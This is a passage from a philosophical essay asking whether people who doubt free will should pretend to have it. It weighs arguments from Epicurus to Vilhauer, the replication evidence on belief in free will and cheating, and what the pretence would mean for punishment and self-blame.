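That would be a fault in her, though it wouldn't make her free. Luca Zanetti, writing in *Free Will and Epistemology*, a 2019 special issue of the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy*, considers the possibility that we can't avoid presupposing that we are free, even though we have very good reasons to think we aren't. He compares this predicament to a cage. He doesn't think we are in it, but he denies that being in it would settle the debate in favor of free will.

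Pretending to be free couldn't solve this problem for Ruth either. If she has to think of herself as free before she can decide anything, she has to think so before she can decide to pretend.

Sceptics about leeway who want to recommend the pretence must therefore reject the openness principle. They have a good case for doing so, but it causes them problems later.

### Can a sceptic give advice?

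Critics think that if people can't do otherwise, it is absurd to recommend that they pretend to have free will, because each person is bound either to pretend or not to. The recommendation would be like advising a man who has slipped off a roof to keep falling, when he can't do anything else.

The critic may have two principles in mind. One is that "ought" implies "can," so if Ruth should pretend, she is able to. The other is that "ought" implies "able not to," so if she should pretend, she is also able to refrain.

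The first is popular, and it restricts what a sceptic about leeway can say. Just as Tom may have to stop saying that Nora ought to have come, the sceptic may have to stop saying that people who won't take up the pretence ought to, and say only that it would be better if they did. But she could add that useful advice requires much less than leeway. A doctor who tells a patient to take his tablets assumes that he will take them if she persuades him. She needn't have a view on whether he could have ignored her with the past unchanged.

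The second principle is much less plausible. Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu, in the same 2019 issue, ask us to imagine someone who is unable to hold her hand in a flame for five minutes. She still ought not to do it, because it would injure her, and learning that she would always pull her hand away doesn't remove this reason. They think "ought" implies "can" because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. That reason doesn't apply to demanding what is inevitable, since nobody will find it too hard.

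They add that it can even be worth attempting the inevitable, particularly if the attempt brings it about. Advising the man who has slipped off the roof is pointless because he will fall whatever we say. But advice can help bring about a policy like Ruth's, just as calling the doctor in the lazy argument can help bring about a recovery.

Advice doesn't imply desert either. Elzein and Pernu describe a five-year-old whose parents tell her not to play with live electrical cables. She is probably too young to deserve blame if she touches them, but her parents are right that she shouldn't, because she would get a shock.

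### Can a determinist argue for anything?

Some philosophers go further and hold that determinists defeat their own view by arguing for it. The idea is at least as old as Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC. He said that a man who thinks everything happens by necessity can't criticise someone who denies it, because by his own account the denial happens by necessity too. In another passage he complained that such a man argues as if his opponent were responsible for talking nonsense.

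"Criticise" can mean blame or correct. A sceptic probably shouldn't blame her opponent for his mistakes, but she can point them out, just as Ruth corrects a child's spelling without thinking the child deserves to suffer for it.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that if determinism were true, we should treat what determinists say as conditioned reflexes, not as arguments. James Jordan argued in 1969 that if earlier causes settle what people believe, they believe what the evidence supports only by accident. But Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that the evidence may be among those causes, since a determinist's awareness of it may well be what decides his belief. A. J. Ayer added that a calculating machine's operations are caused and still follow the laws of logic.

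Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972), in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, also want to show that determinism defeats itself, but they regard objections like these as decisive against earlier attempts. Their own argument is more careful:

1. A determinist says that we should explain the experience of choosing as an illusion, because this is simpler than supposing that people really choose between open possibilities.
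2. He is relying on a norm, that we should not complicate explanations needlessly. This in turn relies on a more general norm, that people should take the means their ends require.
3. People may follow such norms or fail to follow them.
4. What makes the difference can't be a determining cause, because then the norm would no longer be a norm.
5. So it must be free choice, and someone can choose freely.

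They stress that this doesn't show that anyone has ever chosen freely. They compare the determinist to a person in bed who is asked "Are you awake, dear?" and answers "No". She may really be asleep. But if she is asked whether she can respond to the question and answers "No", her answer is false even if she mumbled it in her sleep, because she has just responded. In the same way, they think a determinist who argues for his view shows that someone can choose freely, though perhaps nobody is doing so. So even if they are right, they haven't shown that Ruth was free when she decided to pretend.

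The fourth step is the doubtful one. A bookkeeper adds correctly in the morning and makes mistakes when she is tired. We can explain both by their causes and still use the rules of arithmetic to check which of her totals are right. Boyle and colleagues would object that a determinist has to regard his own view and his opponent's as equally the effects of earlier conditions, and so can't rule his opponent's view out. But the readings of a good thermometer and a broken one are both caused too, and we have an obvious reason to trust the good one. They could answer that "we should trust the good one" is another norm. The determinist can accept that norm, because he only has to deny that norms apply solely to people who are able to break them.

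Elzein and Pernu find much the same gap in arguments of this kind. If nobody could have asserted anything other than what they did, then it follows from "ought" implies "can" that nobody ought to have asserted anything else. A determinist can accept this, since he didn't think he ought to assert the opposite. To show that he has no justification for what he did assert, the critic needs the principle that "ought" implies "able not to". But that principle would mean that people who can't help believing that 1 + 1 = 2 have no justification for believing it.

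Robert Lockie, whose 2018 book defends an argument of this kind, warns in his preface to the issue that determinists can't answer the argument just by saying they will do without any "ought" in their account of justified belief. They would have to develop such an account and show that people could think with it. He may be right, but Elzein and Pernu don't rely on that answer. They grant for the sake of argument that people have duties about what to believe, and still find that his conclusion doesn't follow.

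In the same issue, Chevarie-Cossette concludes that Epicurus's charge fails, though he thinks sceptics can learn from it. A recovering heroin addict acts rationally in taking the safe dose his doctor gives him, whether or not he could refuse it, so rational action doesn't seem to require free will. But Chevarie-Cossette thinks sceptics who deny that people can ever do otherwise must give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", or they will lose the distinction between rational and irrational belief. If the principle holds and people never have an alternative, nobody ever ought to believe something other than what she does. Nobody could then believe anything irrationally, and he argues that if nobody can be irrational, nobody can be rational either.

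Another of his lessons matters more for the pretence. He tells sceptics not to claim that people act because of natural events *rather than* for reasons. If people never acted for reasons, Ruth couldn't have adopted her policy for the reason that it helps the school, and there would be no point in explaining its benefits to the staff. But a sceptic doesn't need this claim. She can say that people act for reasons and that those reasons have causes.

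### James's first act of free will

William James, who later became a celebrated psychologist and philosopher, made the most famous decision to treat free will as real, and it has little in common with Ruth's. He made it in his diary on 30 April 1870, when he was 28 and living with his parents. He was badly depressed, he had a medical degree he didn't intend to use, and sometimes he could read for only two hours a day because of his eyes. A year earlier he had told a friend that he felt we were "wholly conditioned", so that physical laws account for every "wiggle of our will".

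James had just been reading the French philosopher Charles Renouvier, who defined free will as keeping a thought in mind because one chooses to, when one might have had other thoughts. James saw no reason why this had to be an illusion, and resolved to assume "until next year" that it wasn't. "My first act of free will shall be to believe in free will," he wrote. He planned to spend the rest of 1870 speculating less, reading books that favoured moral freedom, and building good habits. After 1 January, he thought, he might safely return to metaphysics and scepticism.

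He kept a version of the idea. In a passage on Information Philosopher's *Relations of Belief and Will*, he says that the first act of free will would naturally be to believe in free will.

The presupposition critique doesn't apply to James, because he was undecided about free will, rather than denying it, when he made his resolution. He was trying to believe in it, not to pretend. He didn't contradict himself whether or not he had free will, though if he had none, he was wrong to call the resolution an act of free will.

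James's resolution isn't evidence of free will either. A determinist would say that his misery gave him a motive and Renouvier gave him the idea. The plan itself depends on causes, since James expected that reading certain books and repeating certain acts would change how he felt. This might work just as well if physical laws governed every movement.

It is hard to tell how well it worked. A week later he thought he was starting to climb out of the "sloughs of the past three months". But the next winter he wrote to a friend that he lived on newspapers, novels and biographies, and avoided serious thought and anyone who might provoke it. In November 1872 he thanked Renouvier for giving him his first intelligible and reasonable idea of freedom, and said he was beginning to be reborn to moral life. By then Harvard had also given him a job.

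### What is left to pretend?

Sceptics who deny leeway and recommend the pretence are left with a dilemma.

Perhaps deciding requires only that a person doesn't yet know what she will do and expects to act on her own judgement, which sceptics about free will already grant. If so, a sceptic can pretend to have free will without contradicting herself. But she can also choose her lunch, her job and her husband without contradicting herself or pretending anything, so the pretence is of very little use in ordinary decisions.

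Or perhaps deciding requires her to believe that she has leeway. The pretence would then be meant to supply a belief that she lacks and every decision needs. But she couldn't consistently decide to pretend, because that decision would need the belief too, and pretending to have the belief wouldn't give it to her.

The dilemma doesn't settle every case. Even if ordinary decisions don't need the pretence, it may still help Skye keep her resolution to visit her mother. And someone who is merely unsure about leeway, as James was, can assume that they have it without contradicting their beliefs, though they aren't pretending, at least not in Ruth's way.

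Coyne's position looks odd in this light. In *Moral, religious and free-will fictionalism* (2015), he says that he still feels and acts as if he makes choices, and that he needs this illusion to function. But he thinks that recognising the illusion should change how we judge people and how the courts treat them. So he keeps the pretence when making choices, though he could probably choose without it, and wants to drop it for blame, where pretending would change what people say and do.

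Pretending about desert mostly avoids the dilemma. Ruth can decide to tell the bully that he deserves his detention without anyone deserving anything, so her decision doesn't depend on what she denies. She is also really pretending, because she doesn't believe what she tells him. If nobody can decide without believing in leeway, she can believe in leeway and still deny desert. A sceptic who denies both would then have a problem, but only because she denies leeway, and she would have the same problem if she stopped pretending and told the boy the truth.

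Nelkin might disagree, because she thinks rational deliberators must see themselves as accountable. Whether they must depends on what "accountable" means. Ruth can accept that she must explain her policy to the parents, and change it if it does harm, without thinking she would deserve to suffer for getting it wrong.

So the pretence about desert is consistent, but it may not be necessary. *What's desert got to do with it* (2025) argues that people can take part in our moral practices without believing in basic desert, using only a minimal, practical idea of responsibility. On that view, Ruth could truthfully tell the boy that he has frightened a classmate, that the school won't put up with it, and that he will stay behind on Friday. If he takes this as seriously as he would take being told that he deserves punishment, she has no reason to pretend.

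## Do people need the pretence, and what does it cost?

Ruth adopted her pretence because she thought her school would run better with it, and Wegner thought people who live as if they had free will tend to be happier and healthier. Both are claims about what would happen if people stopped, so we can look for evidence. A few people say they have stopped, and psychologists have tried to find out how others behave when they start to doubt that they are free.

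### Blackmore and the Christmas lights

Blackmore says that she neither believes in free will nor feels that she has it. She uses "free will" to mean the power of an inner self to start actions that nothing earlier caused. Losing the feeling took her decades. According to her diary, she was already trying to loosen the grip of her own will in 1977. She later practised mindfulness intensively and went on solitary retreats.

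Her main example is a cold, wet Sunday evening in December, when her village is about to switch on its Christmas lights. She is sitting by the fire, and wants both to support the event and to stay warm. She lets these thoughts come and go without trying to settle the matter, and may even wonder, as an onlooker would, whether she will go. Then she finds herself reaching for her coat. Afterwards, she avoids telling herself that an inner self made the decision, and she thinks this may be the most important part. William James described getting out of bed on a freezing morning in much the same way, saying that we argue with ourselves for a while and then notice that we have got up.

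This is close to what Searle's diner proposed when he told the waiter he would wait and see. It works for Blackmore because her reasons for going and for staying keep occurring to her while she waits, and one set eventually moves her. When her students asked why anyone without free will would bother to get up in the morning, she told them to stay in bed and find out. They got up because they were bored or wanted coffee or the toilet.

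She also describes a junction near Bristol where she used to agonise over whether to take the quick way home or the pretty one. One day she stopped bothering and just paid attention to the red light. When it changed she drove off, and she has forgotten which way she went. She says harder decisions have resolved themselves too, though some took days.

Blackmore thinks she must still face the consequences of her actions, because even without an inner self there is a whole living person who can take responsibility and whom others can hold responsible. If she promised to help with the lights and then stayed by the fire, she could apologise and make up for it. A sceptic about moral desert can accept all of this.

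Blackmore (2005) wrote, "I now have no feeling of acting with free will", but in the later chapter she admits that the feeling sometimes comes back, usually when she can't decide whether to accept an invitation or go on working. She then reminds herself, following a remark Dennett made about a different intuition, that she can have a feeling without believing it.

### What can one person's report show?

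Searle holds that nobody can get rid of the conviction of being free, even if philosophy persuades them that it is mistaken. One real exception would refute him, and Blackmore would be one if she has lost the feeling. Some people tell her that she must be lying, or deluding herself to protect her theory. She replies that she has no idea how to convince them, except by suggesting that they try to lose the feeling themselves. Her disagreement with Searle is no reason to call her a liar, but she could be honestly mistaken. She had reasons to hope that the feeling had gone, because she had spent decades trying to lose it and her theory was that it was an illusion. Her two accounts also differ about whether it has gone.

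The neuroscientist Sam Harris makes a similar claim. According to Nautilus' *Do We Have Free Will?*, he asks his podcast listeners to think of a film and watch what happens. Some titles come to mind without the listeners choosing them. Harris infers that people can see through the experience of free will if they pay enough attention. However, few people feel that they choose which ideas occur to them. A better test would be to choose between two films while a friend waits for an answer, because people are more likely to feel free at that point.

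Even if Blackmore's report is accurate, it is mainly about the sense that an inner self produces her decisions, which is different from the sense that she has leeway. On that Sunday evening she still considers both going and staying. Van Inwagen could say this shows that she believes she can do either, while Pereboom could say that she just doesn't know yet which she will do. We can't tell from her report who is right. The feeling does come back when she is undecided, which Nelkin might expect, because she thinks that people have a sense of freedom by virtue of deliberating. Kapitan might answer that the feeling is largely her awareness that she hasn't made up her mind.

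She has taught courses and written books, so she is a good counterexample to the claim that everybody needs to feel free, or pretend to, in order to function. But her case doesn't show how many other people could function without either, or whether doing so would be worth decades of practice.

She also cannot tell us whether they would behave well. She thinks that people who give up the illusion of an inner self, as many mystics and Buddhists have, generally behave well, but she calls this "a great leap of faith". She cites the psychologist Guy Claxton, who says that when he gave up the idea of controlling himself he did not run amok and became a better neighbour, but we have only his own account of this. People who spend years meditating may also have been unusually gentle to begin with.

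### Cheating at arithmetic

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) is the best-known attempt to test the effects of disbelief in free will. In its first experiment, which had only 30 participants, some students read a passage from a book by Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion. Others read a passage from the same book that did not mention free will. All the students then did arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters said that a fault in the program would make the answers appear on the screen unless the students prevented it, and told them to solve the problems themselves. The students who had read the argument against free will let the answers appear more often.

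In the second experiment, students read and thought about a series of statements, and some were given statements that denied free will. They then took a test and paid themselves for each correct answer. Those who had read the statements against free will paid themselves more. According to The Psychologist, they had probably cheated. When the researchers marked the answers of two other groups, one of which had read the same statements, neither group did as well as these students claimed to have done.

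Vohs and Schooler warned that if such messages make people less ethical, it is "imperative" to find ways of "insulating the public against this danger". That is a lot to conclude from two experiments, but if Vohs and Schooler were right, sceptics would have a reason to recommend the pretence, or at least to be careful about whom they told of their views.

### Trying it again

Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the first experiment in 2015 and found no effect on cheating, possibly because the passage was hard to understand and the questionnaire about free will was unreliable. A later replication in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* tested this explanation by randomly assigning 621 people either to the old procedure or to one with an easier text and a better questionnaire, but the improvements made no difference.

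For *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues ran five more studies with almost 2,500 participants in total, and registered their plans for four of them in advance. They described their efforts to reproduce the original findings as "largely unsuccessful". They concluded that people's beliefs about free will are harder to change than earlier work had implied, and that the link between these beliefs and immoral behaviour may be less consistent.

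*Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It found that arguments against free will lower people's stated belief in it by about 0.29 of a standard deviation, which is a small change. If you picked at random one person who had seen such arguments and one who hadn't, the first would report the weaker belief about 58 times in 100.

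Effects on behaviour were much less certain. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that people who had seen arguments against free will showed more of the behaviour.

| | Average effect | 95% interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antisocial behaviour in general** | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.00 |
| **Cheating** | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.00 |
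| **Conformity** | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.00 |
| **Punishing others** | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0.00 |

The correction adjusts for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, which can happen if researchers publish only striking results. In this case, the larger studies tended to find no effect. When a correction overshot and reversed the direction of an effect, Genschow and colleagues recorded the effect as zero. They warn that the corrections for cheating, conformity and punishment rest on few experiments. They also analysed all kinds of outcome together and found no clear evidence for or against an effect.

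Even a reliable increase in cheating would have been hard to interpret, because the arguments changed more than belief in free will. On one set of questionnaires, they reduced belief in a separate mind or soul at least as much as belief in free will, and on another they slightly increased belief in fate. Fatalism would give a student a reason not to bother with the arithmetic, but determinism would not.

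There is also some doubt about whether participants change their minds at all. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (Genschow, Protzko and Braem, 2026) describes experiments in which people read a text against free will and answered questions about their beliefs that day and again later. In two experiments, the readers still reported weaker beliefs the next day, and in one of these, also a week later. In a third, the researchers made sure that participants didn't connect the later questions with the text, and the later effect disappeared. So in the first two, participants may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

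If many participants in earlier experiments were doing this too, we can't learn much about disbelief from those experiments. The failure to find more cheating then counts against Vohs and Schooler's finding, but it is only mildly reassuring about how people would behave in a society that had really stopped believing in free will.

### Are believers happier?

Wegner's claim about happiness has better support. *Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (2026) surveyed 1,381 people in five European countries about their mood as they went about their day. Those who believed more strongly in free will were in a good mood more often. PsyPost's *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* reports that in the first of these studies, each extra point on the belief scale went with 15 per cent higher odds of feeling good, after allowing for self-control, religion, general satisfaction with life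 and several other things. In a separate experiment with 1,053 people, those who read arguments for free will felt better afterwards than those who read arguments against it.

But the experiment compared good news with bad news, so it can't show whether the first text cheered people up or the second depressed them. People might also feel low for an hour after learning that any belief they valued was false, which is very different from the mood of someone who has disbelieved in free will for years. Wegner told Blackmore that his research gave him a sense of peace, because he no longer felt he had to control everything he did.

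### Nobody in these experiments is pretending

All these studies compare people who believe in free will with people who believe in it a little less. Ruth doesn't believe in it at all but acts as if she did. To test her policy, a psychologist could recruit several hundred people who already deny free will and ask half of them to talk and think for three months as if they and everyone else had it. The other half would try to act on what they believe. At the end, the psychologist could ask both groups how they felt and ask their colleagues how they had behaved.

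None of the published experiments that Genschow and colleagues list, which go up to 2019, tests the effects of pretending. Their list covers attempts to change people's beliefs, so such a test might not have qualified, but the 2026 studies don't include one either. The evidence that the pretence makes sceptics happier or better behaved is therefore mostly testimony like Wegner's, and is no stronger than Blackmore's testimony that she manages without it.

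Believers do seem to have one advantage that a pretender might share. Krueger (2026), in *Free Will: Reality and Perception*, reports that people are more likely to trust a partner who believes in free will, and more willing to play a game with him in which the players depend on each other. It isn't clear whether they plan to cooperate with him or take advantage of him. If this holds outside the laboratory, a sceptic could gain by passing as a believer. But she would be deceiving people, and she might lose the advantage if she explained her policy to them, as Ruth is willing to do.

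### Should sceptics keep quiet?

Smilansky's illusionism is a different proposal, because it is about people who still believe in free will. Feltz and Nadelhoffer (2007), in *Folk intuitions, slippery slopes, and necessary fictions*, separate its claim about what most people believe from its advice that those who know the truth should keep quiet to avoid doing harm. Each needs its own evidence, since either could be wrong without the other. The claim about belief is less obvious than it sounds, because Genschow and colleagues cite studies suggesting that compatibilist views are more common among the public than philosophers and psychologists had assumed. Someone who thinks that she is free as long as nobody forces her and she can think straight has no illusion for Smilansky to protect. The cheating experiments, which once seemed to support the advice to keep quiet, hardly support it since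 the replications.

Tom Clark argues in *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* (2005) that the fiction is unnecessary. He points out that Smilansky agrees that moral values can be justified without libertarian free will, but worries about motivation. We often want wrongdoers to feel guilty, and Smilansky thinks they are unlikely to if they are convinced they could not have acted otherwise. Clark replies that this is a psychological prediction, and that nobody should restrict what the public learns because of an untested prediction. He compares it to the claim that people need to believe in God to be good. He also suspects that our moral feelings came first and led people to believe in free will, in which case the feelings would mostly survive without the belief.

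Clark predicts that people who stopped believing in libertarian free will would want less revenge, take more interest in the causes of crime and be less willing to accept extreme inequality. These predictions need testing as much as Smilansky's do. One piece of evidence for them is *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries*, a survey of 8,917 people in which those who believed more strongly in free will tended to be more punitive. But perhaps wanting to punish wrongdoers makes people keener to believe that wrongdoers are free. In the experiments, weakening belief in free will had no reliable effect on how much people punished.

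So the evidence gives little support to Smilansky's fears or Clark's hopes. I think Clark still has the better case, because keeping quiet has a drawback that doesn't depend on any prediction. If a philosopher believes that nobody has free will and a student asks her whether it exists, she can keep quiet only by misleading him or changing the subject. To justify doing this to every student who asks, she would need good evidence that an honest answer does harm, and so far she doesn't have it.

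### Can a false belief help people learn?

Most defences of the illusion appeal to its practical benefits. Tollon (2023), in *Free Will as An Epistemically Innocent False Belief*, argues that believing in free will also helps people acquire knowledge, even if the belief is false. He borrows the idea of "epistemic innocence" from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who uses it for delusions. A false belief is innocent in this sense if it meets two conditions:

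1. It gives the person a significant benefit in acquiring or keeping true beliefs, or in reasoning well.
2. No other belief available to that person at the time would have given the same benefit.

One of Bortolotti's cases is a musician who was paralysed in a car accident. His partner ended their relationship soon afterwards, but he kept believing they were together. The delusion may have helped him cope well enough to talk to his doctors and learn to live with his injuries.

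Tollon thinks believing in free will helps in similar ways. It gives people a coherent picture of themselves and a sense of control, which make them more willing to explore the world. It also leads them to explain their actions to each other, so that others can correct them. In one of his examples, academics rate male applicants above equally qualified women and say the men are more competent. Once they have given that reason, others can check it against the applications.

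These are real benefits, but it isn't clear that they come from believing in free will. The academics could give their reasons, and a colleague could challenge them, without anyone supposing that the academics had leeway or deserved blame. Tollon also cites a 1977 study of people paralysed in accidents, in which those who saw themselves as the cause coped better than those who blamed chance or somebody else. But a determinist can also see herself as the cause of an accident, for example because she drove too fast.

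Tollon admits that the second condition is the weakest part of his argument, because many people don't believe in free will and may get the same benefits anyway. He replies that the condition concerns particular people, and that some of them may find any other account of their actions too implausible to accept. That may be so, but it can't help a sceptic decide whether to pretend, because she has already accepted another account. She also lacks the false belief that was supposed to bring the benefits. If explaining her actions to other people is what helps her learn, she can do that without pretending.

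### Harming people on a premise you reject

An hour's detention on a false premise doesn't do the bully much harm, but a prison sentence is another matter. Vilhauer (2012), in *Taking Free Will Skepticism Seriously*, argues that doubts about free will matter in practice because people suffer on the assumption that they have it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. There is an extremely strong reason not to harm people intentionally, which all mainstream ethical theories accept.
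2. An argument for harming someone anyway has to meet a high standard, and for serious harm it has to meet the highest, something like proof beyond reasonable doubt.
3. One common argument is that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer for what he did, which is true only if he acted with free will.
4. So if there is reasonable doubt about free will, nobody should seriously harm a wrongdoer on the ground that he deserves it.

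Vilhauer wants to explain why the doubt would matter if it were reasonable, which he doesn't claim to have shown. Nobody changes how they live because of philosophical doubts about whether other people have minds, so he has to explain why this doubt would be different.

He imagines four shipwreck survivors alone on an island. Al murders Bernie by stabbing him fifty times. Connie thinks that Al deserves to suffer, and Dev wants to defend him. Dev could say that we can't be sure Bernie had a mind. This would weaken Connie's case against Al, but only by suggesting that there may have been nothing wrong with stabbing Bernie. By the same reasoning, there may be nothing wrong with hurting Al. Saying that Al couldn't have known from past experience that stabbing kills people wouldn't help either, because it would also weaken everyone's reasons to be careful with knives. But if Dev says that Al may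 not have had free will, he casts doubt on Connie's reason for hurting Al but not on the reason not to hurt people.

Vilhauer's argument is about people who are unsure, and it applies with more force to someone who pretends. If a judge who has reasonable doubts about whether anyone deserves punishment should not imprison a man on the ground that he deserves it, a judge who thinks nobody deserves anything certainly shouldn't. Acting as if people deserve punishment doesn't make it more likely that they do. A juror who thought the defendant was innocent could not justify convicting him by saying she had decided to act as if he were guilty.

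The judge could reply that she really imprisons the man to protect other people, but talking about what he deserves may keep her from noticing that some months of his sentence protect nobody.

The high standard also creates a difficulty for sceptics who don't pretend. If the justification for seriously harming someone needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so does the claim that locking an offender up will prevent more harm than it causes. Courts can rarely be that sure what one offender will do in five years' time. A sceptic who rejects long sentences because desert is doubtful should be almost as cautious about long detention based on a forecast.

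Smilansky says that it is unjust, at least in one way, to punish people whose actions are not ultimately up to them. Clark answers that nobody could ever have had that sort of control, so it is unfair to judge our practices by its absence. His answer works for detention that makes no claim about what offenders ultimately deserve, which is the only kind he defends. It doesn't work for punishment that does make that claim. Courts once executed women for making pacts with the devil. Those executions were unjust because nobody can make such a pact, and that impossibility was no reason to lower the standard for conviction.

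Vilhauer allows for a milder position, on which doubts about free will count only against arguments for harming people. Ruth could then tell a girl that she has earned the maths prize without meeting the standard required for expelling the bully. This seems right when the praise hurts nobody. It is less clear for large rewards, since people who think the rich have earned their money often think the poor have earned their poverty.

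### Limits and remorse without desert

The previous argument for pretending in court was that the fiction of desert protects offenders from savage sentences that would deter others. Vilhauer agrees that this is a danger, since a theory concerned only with reducing total suffering might sometimes recommend vivisecting a few pickpockets. He proposes instead that people deserve certain treatment just because they are persons, whatever they have done and whether or not they are free. In particular, they deserve to be treated only in ways they could rationally consent to.

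To work out what this permits, he asks us to choose a system of punishment without knowing whether it will punish or protect us. He thinks we would agree to imprison violent criminals, because we would rather risk being imprisoned than being murdered, but in much less harmful prisons than today's. For other criminals we would probably choose fines and community service. Nobody would agree to the vivisection. People might disagree about the details, and someone burgled three times might want prison for burglars too. But this exercise gives a sceptic an upper limit on punishment that she can sincerely believe in.

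Vilhauer also has an answer to Smilansky's worry about guilt. Some wrongdoers come to care about the person they hurt, and then suffer because that person is suffering, as they would for a friend. They also know that they caused the suffering and could prevent more of it in future by acting differently. They can feel this kind of remorse without thinking they deserve to feel bad. Ruth could try to produce it by having the bully listen to the boy he has frightened, which might help them both more than telling the bully what he deserves.

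Appealing to sympathy for the victim won't work on everyone. Some bullies don't care how their victims feel, and a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has no victim to feel sorry for. But telling such people what they deserve doesn't always make them feel guilty either.

### Pretending only about oneself

A sceptic might try to avoid these problems by pretending only about her own choices. Skye could tell herself that she is able to visit her mother whatever has happened up to now, and never tell anyone else that they could have done better. This removes the most serious objection, that she harms other people on the basis of a premise she rejects. She doesn't deceive anyone either, because only she hears the pretence and she knows it is one.

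Whether a pretender could confine the pretence to herself is a question for psychology. Krueger reports that how much free will people think they have correlates very strongly, at about 0.8, with how much they think others have. Most of the people studied believed in free will, and a pretender may find it easier to treat herself differently from others because she knows she has made an exception. But someone who tells herself every morning that nothing can stop her from going for a run may become less patient with a brother who says he can't get out of bed.

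She may also be hard on herself. If Skye doesn't visit her mother, thinking that she could have gone, whatever had happened up to then, will probably make her feel worse. Blackmore thinks that a good deal of ordinary misery comes from agonising over decisions and being angry with ourselves for getting them wrong, and that there would be less of it without the illusion of free will. A smoker who starts again after three weeks might need to hear that relapses are common and have causes, such as the party on Saturday, so that he can plan for the next one. If he pretends that only his own free choice was involved, he may conclude only that he is weak.

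The pretence is most useful before a choice and does most of its harm afterwards, so it would make sense to pretend only beforehand. On the morning of the visit, Skye can tell herself that nothing is stopping her. If she is still at home in the evening, she can drop the pretence, work out what stopped her and ring her mother to arrange another day.
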